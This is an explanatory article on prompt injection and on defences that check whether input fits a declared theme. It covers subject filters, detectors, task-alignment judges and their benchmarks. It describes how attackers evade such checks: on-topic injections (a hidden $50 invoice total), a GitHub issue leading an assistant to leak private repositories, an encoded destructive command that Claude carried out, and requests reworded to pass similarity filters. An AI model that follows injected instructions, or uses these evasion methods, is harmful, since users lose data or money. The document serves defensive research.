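# Adaptive attacks on defences that check whether an input fits its declared theme

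## Prompt injection, consistency checks and adaptive attacks

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read and includes an instruction that neither the software's developer nor its user gave. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can use anything the software is able to do, such as reading an inbox or moving money, or make it tell the user something false. The name dates from 2022.

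In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on real applications. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

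In jailbreaking, a related problem, the user is the adversary and refusal is often the right response. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that under indirect injection the user is innocent and still wants the work done, so an assistant that refuses everything suspicious also fails.

In the running example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice for $500, and the invoice contains an instruction to report a total of $50. "Summarise the invoice" is the user task and "report $50" is the injected task. This is an on-topic injection because the injected task concerns the information the user asked about. The example comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts it with an invoice containing a hidden instruction to produce an advertisement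 instead of the summary.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database engine the command and the user's input separately, so the engine never treats the input as a command. David C argues that a language model can't separate them in this way. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model only predicts the next token.

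Developers tag each part of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags count inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When a text's style suggested one role and its tag another, the classifiers mostly identified the role suggested by the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of the trials with the least role confusion and 70% of those with the most.

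Researchers have been trying for a few years to make language models separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found that none of the nine models it examined had a dedicated mechanism for this, and that neither prompt changes nor fine-tuning supplied one that was reliable and left the model useful. *ASIDE* (2025) instead changes the architecture, rotating the numerical representation of every data token so that the same word enters the model differently as data than as an instruction.

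Even with a perfect boundary, the meaning of a sentence could still depend on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells its reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That sentence is content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate order if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

### The declared theme and four ways of checking it

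A consistency check accepts an input only if it fits a declared theme, meaning its expected subject or task. The theme can come from the developer ("this assistant handles bills"), the user ("summarise this invoice") or the surrounding document (line items, a total, payment terms). Defenders hope that an attacker will want something different from the user and that the difference will show in the input.

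Four kinds of check look for it in different places:

- Subject filters compare a request with the subjects the assistant is allowed to handle and turn away the rest.
- Detectors of out-of-place text scan a document for passages that read like commands or that do not belong with their neighbours.
- Task-alignment judges, often a second language model, decide whether an instruction or a proposed action contributes to what the user asked for.
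- Checks on internal state or repeated runs measure the model's activations as it reads, or run the assistant again under an altered task and compare what it does.

The $50 instruction is awkward for the first two straight away, since it is about an invoice and sits in one.

### What the attacker can write, see and query

He and colleagues set out the usual threat model for indirect prompt injection. The attacker can write anything into the data the assistant retrieves, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the program that executes the assistant's actions. Whoever wrote the fraudulent invoice, for example, controls only the page. He and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the technical details of the defence and lacks only secret credentials. This assumption is standard in computer security, where a defence should not depend on its design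 staying secret.

Knowing the design is one thing, and access to the running system is another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output.
- With black-box access and scores the attacker can only submit inputs, but sees numbers come back, such as a detector's confidence that a text is malicious.
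- With black-box access to outputs alone the attacker sees the final answer or verdict.

The invoice fraudster would normally be at the third level, and He and colleagues treat every adaptive attack in this setting as black-box. Black-box attacks can still be effective. *AutoDojo* (2026) improved its injections using only whether each attempt had worked, with a small budget of queries, and still beat the fixed attacks against many defences. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. However, a real attacker risks exposure with each attempt. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, since an attacker who is still refining an injection will probably leave a trail of them.

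*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows the general field of the assistant's work, such as finance or law, but not the exact task or document. In the experiment, however, the model that wrote the attacks read the actual document first.

### Static, context-fitted and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed text written without feedback from the defence under test. It is typically a template with an override instruction and a slot for the attacker's goal. The attacker uses the same wording in an invoice, a contract or a chat message.

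To create context-fitted attacks, Pai had a language model write each injection in the vocabulary and tone of the host document and banned the usual override phrases. Pai generated three versions of each injection and kept the one whose embedding (a numerical summary of meaning) was closest to the document's. In the invoice, an injection might present the lower total as an accountant's correction. Pai never used the detector's verdict to guide the writing.

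An adaptive attack uses the defence's verdict or other knowledge of that particular defence. The attacker submits an input, observes the result, revises the input and tries again, usually using a program to make the revisions.

The literature uses "adaptive" loosely. Pai calls the document-matched injections "context-adaptive", but He et al. call an attack static if its author finishes it before the run starts and never queries the target. Pai's attacks are static by that definition. A defence described as "robust to adaptive attacks" may therefore have been tested only against attacks that were not adjusted in response to it.

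The results do not support ranking the three grades by strength. In Pai's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fitted injections succeeded less often than static ones (11.8% against 18.9%), but on Gemini 2.0 Flash they succeeded more often (65.9% against 55.4%). *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with fitted attacks succeeding more often on Llama and much less often on Gemini (21.1% against 38.9%). Blending in helps an injection evade a detector, but the model may be less likely to follow its polite suggestion than a blunt order.

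Feedback is a more dependable advantage. He and colleagues ran static and adaptive attacks against a range of defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, and took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues report much larger increases, with success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences they attacked.

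### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. Detection rate is the share of attacks that a check flags, and false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Utility is the share of trials in which the assistant completes the user's task. Researchers measure it on clean inputs (benign utility) and with an injection present (utility under attack).

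In a hypothetical example, a firm runs 200 invoices through its assistant. Half contain the $50 instruction, and a check withholds any invoice it flags.

| Invoices | Flagged and withheld | Passed, false total reported | Passed, correct summary | Passed, other error | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With injected text | 60 | 25 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless | 8 | 0 | 88 | 4 | 100 |

The detection rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 8%. The attack success rate (ASR) is 25 out of 100, or 25%. Counting only the 40 attacks that got past the check would give 62.5%, so reports of ASR need to state the denominator. Benign utility is 88%. Utility under attack is only 13%, because users get no summary when the check withholds their invoice.

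Not all of the 40% of attacks that the check missed succeeded, since the model ignored some of them on its own. ASR can also exceed the share of attacks that a detector misses. In Pai's static trials on Llama, the detector missed only 6.2% of the injections, yet 18.9% succeeded. Both figures can hold only if the assistant still read documents that the detector had flagged, so this ASR describes the assistant without its guard.

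A defence that lowers ASR can also make the assistant less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the assistant. The detector reduced ASR from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also halved benign utility, which is measured without attacks, from 83.0% to 41.5%.

In the invoice case, a successful attack also spoils the user's task, but other attacks leave the task intact. If an injection makes the assistant send a report to the user's supervisor and a copy to the attacker, the run can count towards both ASR and utility, which is why *SecOPD* (2026) warns that the two are not mutually exclusive.

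### AgentDojo

Most of the later studies take their numbers from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (*AgentDojo*, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack messaging channel, a travel agency and a bank. The assistant receives a user task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and calls tools that read and change the simulated data. Some of that data contains placeholders for injections. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that these placeholders are inside realistic content, such as an email body, where untrusted text would naturally appear.

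After each run, ordinary program code checks whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's was, for example by looking for a sent email or a transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge the results because a good injection might hijack that model too. Their measure of utility under attack is stricter than the plain definition because it also requires that the attack left no side effects.

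The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which give 629 test cases when paired within each setting. Newer papers report 949 cases. The entire increase is in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 cases to 560. The maintainers merged in new workspace attacks on bulk data from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy listed in the US government's data catalogue. Attack success rates on AgentDojo from 2024 and 2026 may therefore cover different cases.

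AgentDojo's bigger limitation is its standard attack, a single generic message telling the assistant to do the malicious task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add adaptive attacks, and warned that a defence can easily stop any one fixed text. Many papers use the standard message anyway. *SecOPD* used it for its AgentDojo results, even though the paper is about adaptive injection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced the message's success rate to zero by having a second model clean every tool result. They took this as a sign that the benchmark was too easy, and they also found bugs in it.

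Recent models hardly need a defence against the original workspace attacks. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna without a defence on 40 of these cases, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then had a model rewrite the same 40 so that each injection stayed on the user's topic, changed only content, not the choice of actions, and took effect under a stated condition. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Because all three properties changed at once, the result cannot show how much of the increase came from staying on topic.

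## Why a malicious instruction can fit the theme

Most consistency checks compute a score *s*(*x*, *T*) for how well an input *x* fits the declared theme *T*, and accept the input if the score is at least τ, a threshold that the defender chooses. In a subject filter, the score might be the similarity between a request and a description of the permitted subjects. A task-alignment judge that answers yes or no gives a score of 1 or 0.

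Write *P*(*x*) for the chance that the assistant does what the attacker wants after reading *x*. Without a check, the attacker looks for the input with the highest *P*(*x*). With a check, the attacker has the same aim and a smaller pool to choose from:

maximise *P*(*x*) subject to *s*(*x*, *T*) ≥ τ

The check removes inputs that do not fit their declared theme, regardless of whether they are harmful. It therefore helps only to the extent that effective attacks are rare among the inputs that remain. In the invoice example, it removes the hidden advertisement but leaves the $50 instruction.

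How much the theme check helps depends on how long the attacker can search. Suppose the best attack overall succeeds 70% of the time and the best attack that fits the theme succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can search for long enough loses only ten percentage points. But if only one in 200 of the fitting texts an attacker can think of works, guessing blindly takes about 200 tries on average, and somebody may notice the failures first. An attacker who gets feedback from the defence needs fewer tries.

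A detection rate measured on static attacks gives neither of these quantities. It is the share of a fixed list of attacks that falls outside the accepted pool, and a capable attacker will not choose from that list. The defender can raise τ to shrink the pool, but then more legitimate invoices fail the check too.

### Subject, task and authority

"Fits the theme" can mean that an instruction is about the right subject, that following it would help with the user's task, or that it came from someone entitled to give it. An instruction can easily have one of these properties without the others. In the made-up cases below, a user has asked an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice.

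| What the assistant reads | On the subject | Serves the task | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the invoice asking for an advertisement | No | No | No |
| A line in the invoice asking the assistant to log the payment as $50 | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster's bank details in place of the supplier's | Yes | Appears to | No |
| The supplier's real bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company rule to delete temporary files after each session | No | No | Yes |

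The two sets of bank details may differ only in their digits, so the assistant cannot tell them apart by reading the invoice. It would have to compare the account number with a record kept elsewhere. The company rule causes the opposite problem, because a strict check on subject or task would reject an order that the assistant should follow.

The last section gave an example of a sentence that is content under one user task and a command under another. An instruction's authority can also depend on who sent it, even when the words and the task stay the same. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a share offering, which may be a legitimate request if a colleague sent it and an attack if an outsider did.

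A trusted sender does not guarantee that an instruction is safe either. Chang and colleagues examine a real attack on Skills, packages of instructions that users install for Anthropic's assistant Claude. The attacker took a legitimate package of security advice and added invisible characters that directed Claude to run a command. The user trusted the package but had not authorised everything inside it. Conversely, an invoice from a stranger is untrusted but still contains the total that the user needs. Chang and colleagues hold that the user's task and the system's policies limit a source's authority.

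### On-topic and off-topic injections

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, classify injections along nine dimensions with two categories each. Each label applies to the combination of the injected instruction, the user's task and the system that processes them. The most relevant dimension here is topic relation, which separates the hidden advertisement (off-topic) from the $50 instruction (on-topic). An injection is on-topic only if it seeks an unauthorised change to the information or actions involved in the user's task.

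In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published the best-known on-topic attack, which uses GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults in public "issues". The attacker posts an issue in a public repository and makes it look like an ordinary fault report. A user then asks an assistant to look into it, and the assistant reaches GitHub through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The issue's text leads the assistant to collect information from the user's private repositories and publish it in the public one through a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The assistant can still resolve the issue.

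A subject filter would be unlikely to flag this attack, because the user asked for work on GitHub, the injected text is in a GitHub issue, and the assistant responds with GitHub actions. But the user never authorised moving private information into a public place.

Chang and colleagues also classify an attack on Claude's computer-use feature as on-topic. The user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which gave the document some real authority. Claude refused a destructive command written plainly, but carried it out when the attacker encoded it and presented decoding as part of the setup. The other four of their six real cases are off-topic. They chose the six for variety, so the proportion doesn't show how common on-topic attacks are.

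The boundary between on-topic and off-topic attacks is hard to draw. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both are travel. They suggest that each provider define the boundary for its own application. Under their labelling rules, a shared platform, data source or tool is not enough to make an attack on-topic. In one test case, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and the injection asks for a separate transfer that would disclose which music service the user subscribes to. The human label was off-topic, but GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the models they tried as an automatic labeller, chose on-topic because both requests involved a payment.

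By that rule the GitHub label is debatable, because it was chosen on the grounds that the malicious actions came through the same GitHub workflow. One could defend the label on the grounds that programmers also normally deliver fixes through pull requests. But if researchers who can see the full case can disagree about its topic, a filter that uses a similarity score is unlikely to do better.

An attacker can also reword an off-topic injection so that it counts as on-topic but does the same harm. Chang and colleagues had a model do this to an injection that told the assistant to send all the user's cloud files to an outsider. The rewritten version asked for the same theft and added the email addresses of people invited to an event, which was what the user had asked about. It counted as on-topic because their rule requires only one of the attacker's objectives to concern the user's task. A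 check that looks for some connection with the theme would have the same weakness, but requiring every part of an instruction to serve the task would avoid it, at least in this case.

Attackers often do not know what the user will ask. Chang and colleagues point out that attackers can therefore write an instruction that takes effect only when the user's request matches a chosen topic. For example, an instruction in an invoice can apply only when the user asks to pay that invoice.

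### Precedents in intrusion detection, spam filtering and vision

The argument about accepted inputs goes back at least to *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002), which studied detectors that look for break-ins by watching system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Such a detector first records a program in normal use and stores every sequence of six consecutive calls. It then treats any sequence missing from the store as suspicious. The declared theme is, in effect, what the program usually does.

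Wagner and Soto let *A* be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm and *M* the set that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap. They described both sets as finite-state machines, so a program could search for an overlap in less than a second and produce an example.

*M* turned out to be large because attackers can pad an attack with system calls that do nothing. Almost any call does nothing if the attacker gives it an invalid argument, but the detector still records it as an ordinary call. Wagner and Soto took a published attack on a file server, which the detector pH caught in its original form, and let their program insert unlimited padding. The first search found no version that pH would accept, because three of the calls that the attack needed could not be reached through the record of normal behaviour.

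They then changed the attack so that it added an administrator account to the password file instead of opening an interactive session for the intruder. This time the program found a sequence with no mismatches. The sequence was well over a hundred calls long, and only eight of those calls carried out the attack. The first result was correct only for one version of the attacker's goal. Similarly, an attacker who cannot make an assistant email the company's accounts may settle for making it report a false total.

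The detector had another gap, similar to the bank-details problem. It recorded which calls a program made but not their arguments, so opening a harmless library looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto advised designers to check arguments and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. They acknowledged that their experiment covered only one attack, one server program and one detector. They tested the sequence against the stored record with a related tool and never ran it as a live attack. Later detectors also examined a program's internal position at each call, and *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* presented a way to evade those too.

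Spam filters came closer to the score and threshold described above. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who needs words with positive weights can therefore keep them and add enough words with negative weights to bring the total below the threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words this takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on nearly half a million labelled messages from Hotmail users.

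Random dictionary words hurt the spammer, because so many spammers already used them that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words worked, but getting half of the blocked spam through took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best lists came from comparing public collections of ordinary English and spam, then taking the words that were much more common in the ordinary text. With the right collection, fewer than 150 words were enough for either filter. But the right collection was hard to guess. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes (112 words) and the worst against maximum entropy (735).

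The attacks described so far used no feedback from the filter. When Lowd and Meek let the attacker send test messages and see which ones were blocked, adding 30 words was enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. This adaptive attack needed more than 70% less padding than the context-fitted attack against either filter. In their preliminary experiments, frequent retraining helped the filters recover.

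Padding does little harm to a spam message, because a human reader can skip it. In computer vision, fitting the theme had more visible side effects. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked a system that recognises objects in photographs and then checks whether they belong together. In their example, an attacker who makes the system recognise a stop sign at an intersection as a speed-limit sign will trip the check, because speed-limit signs do not normally stand at intersections. ADC therefore alters the rest of the image as well. In one photograph, it made the system recognise a car as a television and part of the car park as a table.

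The method first finds changes that fool the recogniser. It then works out what the check's internal description of the scene must be to pass as normal, and adjusts the image to produce both the false object and that description. Yin and colleagues set the check to reject 10% of harmless images. The table gives their results on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. Multiplying the first two percentages gives the last one, the share of all attempts that both fooled the recogniser and passed the check.

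| Attacker's goal | Attack | Fooled the recogniser | Passed the check, among those | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's category | Ordinary | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| Change an object's category | ADC | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| Hide an object | Ordinary | 98.6% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Hide an object | ADC | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Make an object appear | Ordinary | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
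| Make an object appear | ADC | 68.2% | 96.4% | 65.7% |

ADC was slightly worse at fooling the recogniser in the first task and much worse in the third, but it gained far more than it lost by passing the check. The attacker also did not need the defender's models. Yin and colleagues trained substitute models on different photographs, designed the attacks against those, and got similar results on the real system.

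They also found that the attack tended to succeed less often when photographs contained more objects, probably because the attacker had to keep more things consistent with one another. It was also harder when the attacker could alter only the target object and not its surroundings. Under that restriction, ADC fooled the recogniser in 66.7% of attempts to change a category and 34.5% of attempts to make an object appear. Only about 33% of attempts to make an object appear both fooled the recogniser and passed the check, a lower rate than that of the ordinary attack when it could alter the whole image. A rough parallel in text is the difference between a fraudster who writes a whole invoice and one who can add only a single comment to somebody else's contract.

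These precedents show that an input can often pass a test of normality and still do harm. Their percentages do not carry over to language models, because an image attack can use gradients to make thousands of tiny changes that nobody sees, while an injection has to work as language.

### Where the argument weakens

Constraining inputs to a theme can still be useful if it leaves the attacker few options, and one way to do that is to make the theme narrow. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard laboratory tasks, such as text classification, with 30 applications that people had built on OpenAI's platform. On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against the laboratory tasks and 32.0% against the applications. Attacks also succeeded more often against the applications on the two other models in the main experiment.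 Cui and colleagues think that an open-ended assistant can easily mistake an injection for a second request from its user, while a model with a specific job is more likely to continue with that job.

That is reasonable but indirect evidence for narrow tasks. The applications differed from the laboratory tasks in more than breadth, and all three models date from 2024. Cui and colleagues also did not write the injections to suit each task, so most attacks on the narrow tasks did not fit them. The $50 instruction, by contrast, would fit even an assistant that only summarises invoices.

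A closed set of permitted outputs gives stronger protection against some attackers' goals. If an assistant can only sort messages into "billing", "technical" and "other", and the software discards anything else, no injection can make it send an email or reveal a file. In Wagner and Soto's terms, the designer has made *A*, the set of things that get through, small enough to inspect by hand. But an attacker may want one of the permitted answers. The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV needs only "approve", so a closed set is a poor defence in that case. It works well when every wrong answer would do little harm.

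Fitting the theme might also make an injection less persuasive, just as it made ADC less effective at fooling the recogniser. The evidence from language models is mixed. Pai's document-matched injections did worse than blunt ones on one model and better on another. Cui and colleagues found that simple attack instructions succeeded more often than complex ones on Llama 3 (39.7% against 24.6%), partly, they suggest, because simple instructions resemble normal user input. But their complex instructions included jailbreak prompts and machine-optimised strings, which the model may have learned to resist in safety training. They also found that injected tasks within the model's usage policy succeeded far more often than harmful ones (48.4% against 13.3%). Asking for a lower total on an invoice does not look like a policy violation, so the model may be more likely to comply, which would offset some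 of what an on-topic attacker loses by being less blunt.

An attacker can also leave out the instruction and have the invoice state a false total of $50 where the assistant will read it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, discuss this problem for investigators who use language models to examine a suspect's devices, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. They observe that a false claim contains no instruction for a defence to detect. The attack then works only if the model believes the claim.

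A malicious instruction that fits the theme can still fail to change a model's output. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Scott Thornton, who planted comments in computer code claiming that someone had already audited it. The comments were on topic and in the right place, but they did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that reviewed the code for security faults. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Thornton's benchmark had 100 samples, which could be too few to show a modest effect.

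Other code-review studies suggest the opposite. *Trusting the Tool* describes a study in which Shahriar and colleagues added cues such as a note that an automated analysis had marked a function safe. All eight models tested were susceptible. The paper also reports that Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems by repeatedly refining the description attached to a code change. Blunt templates could backfire in the same setting by making the reviewer suspicious. *ALIBI* (2026) used a language model to write and adapt misleading code comments, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four vulnerability detectors. Simple comments written without adaptation succeeded far less often.

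Adaptation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the disagreement. The highest success rates come from attackers who revised their text, but the studies used different models, code and kinds of claim, and Shahriar and colleagues' cues had an effect even though *Trusting the Tool* mentions no refinement. The code-review results are also a reason not to rely on closed outputs, because a reviewer limited to "vulnerable" or "safe" can still give the answer the attacker wants. *ALIBI* found that separating the code from unverifiable comments was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them.

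## Filters that compare a request with an assistant's permitted subject

Companies often give an assistant a narrow job, such as answering questions about bills, and use a subject filter to reject other requests. The company pays to answer even a harmless off-topic request, such as one for a recipe, and could be liable for off-topic medical or legal advice. The attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer that the developer has ruled out.

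### The three usual forms

The easiest subject filter to add is a rule in the system prompt. The developer lists the allowed and forbidden subjects, often with a stock refusal and a few examples. The model that answers the request also decides whether to answer it, so a user can try to persuade it to answer a forbidden request.

A trained off-topic classifier is a separate model that reads the system prompt and the request and estimates how likely the request is to be off-topic. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe two they built for Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). Their bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the request separately, then compares the embeddings. Their cross-encoder reads the two texts together, so it can relate particular words in one to words in the other.

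The third form uses an embedding model instead of a classifier. The model converts the request and a description of the permitted subject into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the filter accepts the request if they are similar enough. Some filters replace the description's embedding with the average embedding of known legitimate requests.

### How a reworded request crosses a similarity threshold

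The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a description with embedding *a* and a request with embedding *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *b* and adds up the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the arrows in space that the two lists represent, so that only the arrows' directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

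Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for billing and the second for programming. Real embeddings have hundreds or more, and no single number has a neat meaning. The description of a billing assistant is (1, 0). A user's request for a program that sorts a list is (1, 3), which scores 1/√10, or about 0.32. The user then describes the list as overdue invoices and presents the program as part of a billing task, which moves the request to (4, 3). The score rises to 4/5, or 0.80, although the programming number is still 3.

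The scores in this table are also invented. The filter accepts a request if its score is at least the threshold τ.

| Request to the billing assistant | Legitimate | Score | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.70 | τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my March bill higher than February's? | Yes | 0.88 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Can I pay in two instalments? | Yes | 0.74 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
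| I have moved house. What do I need to change? | Yes | 0.55 | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Write a program that sorts a list | No | 0.32 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The same program, reworded as a billing task | No | 0.80 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 makes the filter refuse a customer who has moved house, while still accepting the reworded request. At 0.85 the filter refuses the reworded request, but it also refuses two of the three legitimate ones.

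Plain cosine filters miss many off-topic requests even when nobody disguises them. Chua and colleagues tested one on 17,201 pairs of system prompts and requests. It caught only 42% of the off-topic requests, though 97% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. A different threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) tested a filter for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls. The filter refused any request whose embedding was too far from the average embedding of 86 expert-written questions. They attacked it by putting one to five random export-control terms in front of unrelated questions. The filter still refused most of these, and it held up better than a classifier trained on the same embeddings.

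That is encouraging, but the attack was weak. It drew terms at random from a list of 6,582 and did not use the filter's decisions to pick better ones. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed far fewer added words once they could see which test messages got through. Putting loose terms at the front of a question is also a cruder disguise than rewriting the whole request as a task in the permitted field.

### Off-topic classifiers and what their makers tested

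Training a classifier takes many examples of off-topic requests, which a developer does not have before launch. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them off-topic, and ran their experiments on a small part of these. On the same 17,201 test pairs, the cross-encoder caught 99% of the off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to refuse off-topic requests caught 97% of them on these pairs.

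The cross-encoder did worse on prompts from outside the invented data. Chua and colleagues took jailbreak and harmful prompts from four public collections and paired each with a random system prompt, reasoning that such prompts are off-topic for almost any specialised assistant. The cross-encoder caught between 68% and 83% of them, depending on the collection. The bi-encoder did better than the cross-encoder on these prompts, though slightly worse on the invented data. Because the pairing was random, none of the prompts was tailored to the assistant that received it, so the results are weak evidence of how either filter would handle a user who does tailor the request.

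GovTech has used its off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024. Each team chooses its own threshold, typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is the probability that a request is off-topic, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, unlike in the cosine example.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) looked more closely at requests near the boundary. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, they generated 1,080 conversations between users and single-purpose chatbots and inserted "distractors", user messages that try to pull the chatbot off its task. In one example, a chatbot has just booked a flight to Miami. A question about beaches near Miami follows more naturally from the booking than an abrupt request for a book recommendation, but it is still outside the chatbot's job.

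Language models wrote most of the distractors, and these tended to be abrupt. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore asked two experts to write 100 more for conversations about banking. The experts' distractors were closer in cosine similarity to the message before them, and every model tested deflected fewer of them. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74.0% of the distractors that GPT-4 had written but only 52.5% of the experts'. For a 43-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's distractors, the rates were 99.2% and 74.7%. A second version of that model, trained on distractors from the open model Mixtral, deflected 94.9% of the experts' distractors, but about a fifth of the messages it deflected were legitimate.

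Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Two-thirds of GPT-4's distractors broke a rule about permitted subjects, compared with a third of the experts'. The experts' distractors more often broke rules about tone or forbidden subjects, and a message can break a rule about tone while staying on a permitted subject.

NVIDIA turned this work into a product, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads the developer's rules and the conversation so far and labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". In its description of the model, NVIDIA says it tested the model on the experts' distractors, but doesn't mention any test in which someone revised a request until the model labelled it "on-topic".

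Where a topic check runs matters as much as how accurate it is. NVIDIA's developer tutorial *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* applies the check to the user's input. A request to summarise an invoice passes such a check, which may never examine the invoice or the on-topic $50 instruction inside it.

Training data can include more requests from just outside the boundary. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) grades its training examples by their distance from the assistant's job. The hardest grade consists of reasonable-looking requests in the assistant's field that exceed its stated responsibilities. This makes the boundary more precise, but an attacker can still disguise a request from another field as a legitimate one.

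### OffTopicEval

The largest test of such disguises, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), tests rules set in system prompts. It uses 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booker and a companion for medical patients. Each assistant has a system prompt written for the study, which sets out its role, its allowed and forbidden behaviour, a stock refusal and instructions for resisting prompt injection. The study runs these assistants on 20 models whose weights anyone can download and six closed models.

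The off-topic requests were 3,351 short questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Every assistant received the same questions in plain form. GPT-5 wrote 50 legitimate requests for each assistant, and three people checked that each one fell within that assistant's job.

Lei and colleagues then had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every off-topic question for every assistant. The model placed the question in a detailed scenario from the assistant's field and presented the possible answers as options in a routine task, such as categories for a transaction. The underlying question was supposed to stay the same. This produced 211,113 rewritten questions, including Chinese and Hindi translations.

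To test whether the question had stayed the same, they used another model, Mistral 24B, to extract the core of each original and rewritten version and compare them. It classified 98.55% of the pairs as equivalent. Where both versions were multiple-choice, they also compared the answers, and about 98.97% agreed.

In a separate experiment, five models answered the original questions and the versions rewritten for the bank helper. Each model gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time, and accuracy fell from 81–85% on the originals to 67–71% on the rewrites. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that the disguise makes questions harder to answer correctly, though some rewrites may have changed the question. Either way, a user who gets past the filter with this method gets somewhat worse answers.

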